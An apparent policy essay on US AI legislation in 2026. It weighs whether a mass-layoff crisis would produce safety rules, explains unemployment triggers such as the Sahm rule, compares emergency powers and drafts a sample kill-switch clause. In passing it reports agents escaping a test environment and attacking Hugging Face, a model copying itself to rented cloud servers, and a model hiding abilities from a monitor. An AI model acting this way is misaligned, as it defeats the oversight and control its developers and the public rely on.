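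Money for safety research is the easiest provision to add. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* put the June draft's total funding for CAISI at $300 million, less than 0.3 percent of the $114 billion that a $300 weekly benefit supplement could cost. But officials can later leave research money unspent or cancel it, as the Commerce Department did with most of the CHIPS research funds.

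### Why layoffs do not lead to safety rules

An AI system that does an accountant's work well enough for the firm to dismiss her is working as intended, so it would pass a test for dangerous behaviour. A million lost salaries would not meet the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which does not even count falls in share prices as property damage. Better testing might speed up layoffs a little, since employers give more work to systems they trust.

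Sarma and colleagues recommend that safety measures respond to what AI systems can do, while workforce measures can respond to observed effects such as displacement. This is sensible advice for a planning office, but it gives the sponsors of a relief bill in Congress a good reason to postpone safety measures.

The committees are separate too. In the House, the FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce and to Science, Space, and Technology, as King notes. The kill-switch bill would amend the Homeland Security Act, which another committee normally handles. Unemployment insurance belongs to Ways and Means in the House and Finance in the Senate, and rules on layoffs belong to the labour committees. Congressional leaders can combine provisions from any of these committees, as they did in 2020. But in a three-week negotiation over benefits, the staff who know the safety bills would take part only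 if somebody invited them.

The June draft covered both subjects until its sponsors dropped the workforce title, but it did not win over organised labour. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names unions alongside consumer advocates in its account of the backlash. Unions would have far more influence over a jobs bill than safety groups would, and they would probably use it to seek benefits and limits on layoffs.

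Whistleblower protection has a better chance than incident reporting of surviving in legislation written after layoffs. It is employment law, so a labour committee could write it, the Labor Department could enforce it, and unions would have reason to support it. Incident reporting has a much better chance if the legislation follows an incident.

### Why a jobs crisis might help anyway

The strongest reason to doubt these low figures is that angry voters may not care which kind of AI bill slows the industry down. The 1962 drug-effectiveness rule passed amid public anger over thalidomide, although it had little to do with that drug. If the public wanted stricter control of AI after mass layoffs, legislators would look for bills that were already drafted, and much of that text would be about safety.

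Some policy proposals already combine AI safety with help for workers. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts responses to AI's effects on workers into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts", which include slowing AI down and helping the people it displaces. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting the government block unsafe models and supporting displaced workers, according to Leodex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes government authority to block risky AI models*. Representative Sara Jacobs sponsors both the SAFE AI Act draft and Greg Casar's tax on AI companies. A few members like her could carry text from one negotiation to the other.

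Layoffs of large numbers of programmers would also be evidence of a safety risk, because AI that could replace them could probably do a good deal of AI research as well. Its developers might then improve their models faster than anyone could test them. A senator could use that argument to justify an audit title in a jobs bill without claiming that audits save jobs.

Restrictions chosen to protect jobs may do little for safety, because they may limit the use of AI rather than its development. A ban on AI in call centres, for example, would not restrict the training of new models. It would cut developers' revenue, which might eventually slow them down, but they could also move more of their computing from customers to their own research. And an official who tried to prevent layoffs with a halt power written for catastrophes would probably lose in court.

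Public aid would give Congress more direct influence over developers. A developer that needed a federal loan would find it hard to refuse an annual audit, an incident-reporting duty or a government evaluator. If Congress lent directly to frontier developers after a crash in AI investment, there might be a one-in-three chance or better that it would require audits. The chance would be lower if the money went to banks and data center owners instead, which could well happen.

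But this kind of leverage is weakest if AI is replacing workers on a large scale, which is the case that worries most people, because the companies selling it are probably doing well and do not need a loan. Congress would have to attach conditions to something they already receive. For example, it could let companies keep the faster tax write-off for data center equipment only if they passed a safety audit. The tax committees could add that condition, since they would be writing the unemployment title anyway. In a reconciliation bill, opponents would argue that the condition violated the Byrd rule because the revenue was incidental to the audit.

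### Ways a crisis bill could weaken safety

A crisis bill could also leave safety rules weaker than they were before the shock, most likely by preempting state AI laws in exchange for relief. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House was negotiating a package that would have blocked state AI laws for three years. In return, Congress would have passed the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and age verification. The deal would have blocked state safety laws in exchange for three measures that don't deal with catastrophic risk from frontier models.

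After mass layoffs, preemption could be traded for unemployment benefits. Democrats would probably need President Trump's signature for those benefits, and his administration has repeatedly sought preemption. Many people would object. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause in the June draft, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes opposition from the Alliance for Secure AI and the Tech Oversight Project. The Senate overwhelmingly rejected the 2025 moratorium, but senators could do that without delaying anyone's unemployment benefits. There is perhaps a one in four chance that a jobs law would include some preemption of state safety rules, which is higher than the chance for most of the safety provisions in the table.

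Timing could make this trade worse than it looks. Relief would end after some months, but preemption could last indefinitely. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that preemption in the FRONTIER Act had no sunset. A preemption clause would also normally apply at once, while the federal duties replacing state law might start a year or more later. A supporter of the FRONTIER Act quoted by Capitol Releases wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. A committee could do this with a small amendment in a normal session, but negotiators working over a weekend could easily leave it out.

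Secrecy is another danger, particularly after an incident involving security. Under the June executive order, the National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models count as "covered", and Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* warns that developers may not know whether their models qualify. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Energy Department testing programme Senators Hawley and Blumenthal want would start within 90 days and keep some evaluations classified.

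Some secrecy is necessary. Publishing the method that got around Fable 5's safeguards would have helped anyone who wanted to use it. But if the government classified everything about how a set of agents had escaped, other developers could not check whether their own test environments had the same flaw. A crisis bill could require officials to warn other developers privately within days, which would not conflict with any of the reasons for secrecy.

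The economic argument for speed would be hardest to resist in a recession. The FRONTIER Act defines a model's risk as acceptable when its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that developers would make this calculation themselves before release, when they have a strong incentive to release. In a recession, the same model's benefits would look larger, because every new product would seem to promise growth and tax revenue. Leaders might also speed up data center permits to create construction jobs, or suspend testing deadlines for a year to help struggling companies.

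Congress has done something like this before. The 2008 rescue law confirmed that regulators could suspend an accounting rule the banks disliked.

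## Writing the law before the crisis: triggers, standby powers and expiry dates

Congress could settle questions such as preemption, secrecy and start dates before a shock, while it has time to argue about them. It could pass relief that starts automatically when unemployment rises, and give officials an emergency power over AI models with limits written into the law. Even if neither measure passed, leaders would have finished text to use when they needed it.

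### The case for drafting early

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that there may be little time to plan for job loss before it becomes a populist issue. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) makes a similar point about safety, since Congress can take several years to act and AI could change beyond recognition in that time. Amodei writes that Anthropic and other safety advocates have therefore focused on measures that would make it possible to react quickly later, such as transparency laws, but that these are not enough.

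There is also a little evidence on how unready governments are. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists 65 actions a government might need to take in an AI crisis and rates 13 of them against a set of scenarios. In the vast majority of cases, the research team judged that a government could not act in time unless it had prepared. The exact results deserve little weight, because the team did the ratings itself and rated each item at most twice. The paper's example of a model that copies itself to rented cloud computers is more persuasive. Somebody has to detect the copy, an agency has to take charge, and that agency needs the legal power to make the cloud company act.

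Several groups are now collecting proposals, mostly on jobs. The Center for Shared AI Prosperity, whose founders include the pollster David Shor, accepts ideas of 500 to 1,000 words from anyone, according to the forum post *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity*. It doesn't pay for these, but a polling firm may test whether voters like them. In a separate track, the center picks its favourite submissions and pays the people who sent them to write longer briefs. One proposal it has published, *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026), would have labour unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. In July, the industry-backed nonprofit Partnership on AI brought 46 people from AI companies, unions and other organisations to Washington to work out which actions would be worth taking in either of two very different futures, according to its *Planning for More Than One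 Future*.

The ideas and briefs these groups are producing still need work before they become draft bills. A brief can propose benefits that start "when unemployment rises sharply", but a statute has to specify how sharply, by which measure and for how long.

### When the Sahm rule fires

A trigger is a measurable condition that starts or stops a legal measure automatically. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed one for sending payments to households early in a recession. It compares the average unemployment rate of the latest three months with the lowest such average of the previous twelve months. If u(t) is the unemployment rate in month t, then

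A(t) = [u(t) + u(t−1) + u(t−2)] ÷ 3

S(t) = A(t) − the lowest of A(t−1), A(t−2), …, A(t−12)

and the rule fires when S(t) is at least 0.5 percentage points.

Suppose unemployment has been 4.0 percent for more than a year and then rises quickly. The figures in this table are invented.

| Month | Unemployment rate | Three-month average | Rise above the lowest average | What fires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
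| 0 | 4.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 | |
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.03 | 0.03 | |
| 2 | 4.3 | 4.13 | 0.13 | |
| 3 | 4.6 | 4.33 | 0.33 | |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.63 | 0.63 | Sahm rule |
| 5 | 5.5 | 5.03 | 1.03 | |
| 6 | 6.1 | 5.53 | 1.53 | |
| 7 | 6.8 | 6.13 | 2.13 | |
| 8 | 7.4 | 6.77 | 2.77 | |
| 9 | 7.9 | 7.37 | 3.37 | |
| 10 | 8.3 | 7.87 | 3.87 | |
| 11 | 8.6 | 8.27 | 4.27 | Fixed 8.5 percent threshold |
| 12 | 8.8 | 8.57 | 4.57 | |

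The Sahm rule triggers in month 4, seven months before the fixed threshold, the level Wyden's bill uses for its longest benefits. With a labour force of 172 million, about 1.7 million more people are unemployed in month 4 than at the start, and about 7.9 million more by month 11.

An early trigger will sometimes fire when there is no crisis. The Sahm rule did so in the summer of 2024, when unemployment reached 4.3 percent and no recession followed. A false alarm costs fairly little when it triggers unemployment benefits, because only people without work can claim them. It would cost much more if it triggered payments to every household.

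The rule is also a poor guide to when aid should stop. If unemployment in the example stayed at 8.8 percent after month 12, the Sahm condition would no longer hold by month 24, because the lowest average of the previous year would also be high. The existing programme of extended unemployment benefits had the same problem after the 2008 crisis. One of its triggers required unemployment to be at least 10 percent higher than in one of the two previous years. By late 2010, rates in many states were still high but no longer rising, so Congress let states compare them with a third year. It would be safer to start aid with the Sahm rule and end it only when unemployment falls below a fixed level, such as 5.5 percent.

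### Slow job loss and people who stop looking

If the unemployment rate rises by the same amount every month, its three-month average is always one year's rise above its level a year earlier. The Sahm rule therefore fires only if the rate rises by at least half a percentage point a year. At 0.4 points a year it would never fire, and a rate that began at 4.0 percent would take more than eleven years to reach the 8.5 percent trigger. After five years, unemployment would be 6 percent and about 3.4 million more people would be out of work, but neither trigger would have fired.

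AI could realistically raise unemployment too slowly to trigger the Sahm rule. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who doubts that AI will raise productivity much, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI will probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. That is about one percent a year. If more than half of the people displaced each year found other work or stopped looking for it, the rule would not be triggered.

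Neither trigger would register people who stop looking for work. Suppose three million people lose their jobs and all of them leave the labour force. The number of unemployed people stays at 6.9 million, but the labour force shrinks from 172 million to 169 million, so the unemployment rate rises from 4.0 to 4.1 percent.

A second trigger could cover both cases. Congress could start aid if the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job fell at least one percentage point below its average for a fixed year, such as 2025. That share would fall when people stopped looking for work, and because the comparison year never moves, a slow decline would eventually set off the trigger. The trigger would miss graduates under 25 who had never been hired, and it could go off for reasons unrelated to AI, such as more parents staying home with children. The second weakness matters less for a benefits programme,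 since those parents could not claim unemployment benefits.

### Whether a trigger can depend on AI

Some proposals would respond only to job losses that AI has caused. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (2025) describes an index of job disruption that would trigger a tax on corporate equity in a crisis as severe as the Great Depression. Companies might fight a conditional tax less because they would pay nothing today, but somebody would have to calculate the index.

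The simplest source is employers. Senators Banks and Hickenlooper want companies to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs. These disclosures would be useful for research but risky as a trigger, because employers would know what their answers set off. A company might blame falling sales to avoid a new tax, or blame AI to get its workers better benefits. New York State added a question about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and in the first months no employer answered yes.

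Economists can instead compare occupations that AI could easily take over with those it could not. This assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI. Palagashvili told senators that hiring in many of the occupations most exposed to AI began to fall before ChatGPT came out, so that assumption looks doubtful. Better data could narrow the uncertainty over several years, but a trigger depends on having an answer within a month or two.

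The Argument adds that legislators could easily pick the wrong people to help. Congress might have paid to train radiologists, whom many people once expected AI to replace, or helped early-career workers only to find that mid-career workers needed it more. The attribution problem is a good reason to use triggers for relief that ignore the cause. A tax on AI companies is harder to separate from the question of cause, though Congress could avoid that question by tying the tax to their profits.

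### Two existing standby powers

Unemployment figures should not trigger a halt to an AI model, because a model can be very dangerous without putting anyone out of work. To allow a halt, Congress would need to create a standby power, which is authority that officials may use only once a defined emergency exists. The table compares two old standby powers with the kill-switch bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran.

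| Law | Who starts it | What the government can do | Who can end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act of 1950 | The president, by finding that an action would serve national defense | Put its own orders ahead of other customers' orders, direct scarce goods and services, and collect information from industry | The president, or Congress by letting the power expire |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | The president, by declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest | The president, or Congress by a resolution that the president can veto |
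| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after finding that an incident has occurred | Make a developer cut off users, suspend access or shut a model down | The Secretary, or a federal appeals court |

The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. Supporters of a broad reading can note that President Biden used it to collect reports on training runs, and that its power to direct services might cover computing. Critics of Biden's use replied that Congress had written the act to supply the military, and that a reporting duty for a whole industry stretched it. A president could also use the act against safety measures. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models without some of the company's limits on military use.

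The emergency economic powers act lets the president block transactions, but only those with a foreign connection. It also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption to block President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A developer might argue that the exemption covers model weights. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorize tariffs, which suggests that judges will be reluctant to read new powers into it. An emergency is also harder to end than to declare. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the first emergency declared under the act, over Iran, every year since 1979.

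Export controls have gone further in practice. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein on the June order that cut off Anthropic's newest models. It was the first time the government had enforced export controls against a model already in use. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible, but it is unsettled whether using a model over the internet counts as an "export". The government said a flaw in the safeguards could give users a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow, that regulators already knew of it, and that competing models had it too. No independent body was responsible for deciding who was right.

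President Trump is therefore at least partly correct that the government already has great power over these companies. Rozenshtein objects that no law specifies when officials should use that power or what they have to prove.

### A sample clause

The kill-switch bill is one attempt to supply those rules. Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The following hypothetical clause borrows from that bill and the July FRONTIER Act where it can, because leaders in a hurry copy existing text.

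> (a) *Trigger.* The Secretary of Commerce may order a developer to restrict or suspend a frontier model after finding in writing that the model (1) has escaped its developer's control, including from a test environment, and could cause serious harm, or (2) presents an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. (b) *Scope.* The order shall go no further than the danger requires. It shall give hospitals and other critical services time to switch to a backup system, unless the delay would put more lives at risk. (c) *Time limit.* The order lapses after 45 days. The Secretary may extend it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new written finding for each extension. (d) *Court review.* The developer may challenge the order in the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, which shall rule within 10 days. The order stays in force unless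 the court suspends it. (e) *Independent report.* The Government Accountability Office shall review each order within 60 days, and every use of this power six months before the power expires. It shall publish its findings and let any member of Congress read the classified parts. (f) *Renewal.* This power expires three years after enactment. In the 60 days before that date, each chamber shall vote on a bill to renew it, without amendments and after no more than ten hours of debate. An order in force on that date continues until it lapses. (g) *Other laws.* No federal official may use another law to restrict a frontier model because of a risk described in (a).

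The words "including from a test environment" close a gap in the U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so OpenAI could have argued that the attack did not count. The government could have replied that the test ended once the agents reached another company's computers, but the law should settle that question before an emergency.

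The imminent-risk test in (a) matters too. In Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors say the Secretary could act against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill allows an order only after an incident "has occurred". But it defines an incident very broadly, so a model that hides one of its abilities from a monitoring system counts as one even if no harm follows.

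The bill's orders have no time limit, so an order could easily outlast the danger. A developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The developer can then go to court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The bill also keeps what companies submit out of public records. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the power has no expiry date, so Congress would never have to vote on whether to keep it.

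Renewal requires a new law because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel executive actions by its own vote, without sending the measure to the president. If Congress had to pass a resolution to end a halt order, the president could veto it, so ending the order would usually take two-thirds of both chambers. An expiry date avoids this, but it could also end the power by accident, as happened to the surveillance powers in 2020. The guaranteed vote in (f) reduces that risk but does not remove it, because either chamber can change its own rules and skip the vote.

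In the June dispute over Anthropic's models, this clause would have required the Secretary to explain in writing why one flaw created an imminent risk of catastrophe. It would also have allowed Anthropic to show a court within days that other companies' models had the same flaw. The court might still have sided with the government, since judges rarely overrule officials on urgent security questions.

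### The risk of misuse

Events in 2026 give people good reason to distrust such a power. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law previously used against foreign adversaries, and that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) warns that the proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would decide on a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified.

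The Washington Examiner op-ed *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the switch itself is the danger. A switch could cause harm in at least two ways. Hackers might take over the shutdown mechanism, or a sudden halt could disable services that depend on the model. Part (b) of the sample clause deals only with the second risk. The first is an engineering problem and a reason to leave the switch with the developer instead of giving the government direct control.

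Refusing to write a halt power into law would not prevent misuse, because officials have already improvised one from export controls. The sample clause would improve on that only if part (g) survived. Without (g), an official who wanted to avoid the written findings and the court deadline could go back to export controls. The administration would probably get a sentence like (g) removed from a crisis bill. If Congress had already passed it, the administration would have to ask publicly for its repeal and explain why.

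### Drafts that go out of date

A law written in advance can also prepare for the wrong crisis. Mengesha and colleagues cite Britain, where pandemic influenza topped the official list of risks from 2008 to 2020. The plans did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, so they were little help against COVID-19. Anthropic admits in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI may advance so fast that some of the company's own economic proposals are inadequate before anyone can carry them out. Even the names in a bill can become outdated. According to Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), CAISI has already been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

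Vague wording lasts longer, but courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of a vague law, and the president can now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies. Kornbluh therefore wants the statute to set specific duties and firm deadlines, with default rules that apply if an agency misses a deadline. Congress did this in 1984, when it banned the burial of untreated hazardous waste from set dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards by then. This gave industry a reason to want the standards on time, and the agency largely met the deadlines.

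For AI, Congress could write the harms into the law and leave the technical definitions to an agency. The kill-switch bill would have the Department of Homeland Security update its definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year after that. If the department missed an update, a default rule could apply, such as covering every model at least as capable as those already covered. The sample clause still depends on the term "frontier model", so it would need an agency to define that term and keep the definition current.

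Another danger of old drafts is that they can pass because they are ready, whether or not they are wise. The Justice Department's proposals passed in 2001 partly for this reason. Publishing a draft early lets critics find its faults, as they did with the FRONTIER Act. They can't do that if a company or department keeps the draft private until the crisis.

### Who in Congress could check the text

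Members of Congress need staff who can tell whether a definition makes technical sense. From 1974 to 1995 they had the Office of Technology Assessment, a nonpartisan body that studied subjects from acid rain to lie detectors. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding it and points out that six of the largest technology companies together employ more than 350 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. The executive branch is short of experts too. Kornbluh puts CAISI's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the FDA spends on overseeing drugs.

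Congress still has sources of technical advice without the old office. The Government Accountability Office has had a science and technology team since 2019, and the Congressional Research Service employs specialists. Outside groups also found many of the flaws in this year's bills for free. But these groups choose what to read, and they will not be present when leaders rewrite a clause late at night.

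Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment but never repealed the law that created it, so a single line in a spending bill could bring the office back. Its major studies often took well over a year, far too slow for a crisis. If the office reopened in late 2027 and made halt powers its first study, it might report in 2029. That would be too late to help write a law passed in 2027, but in time for the first renewal vote under the sample clause.
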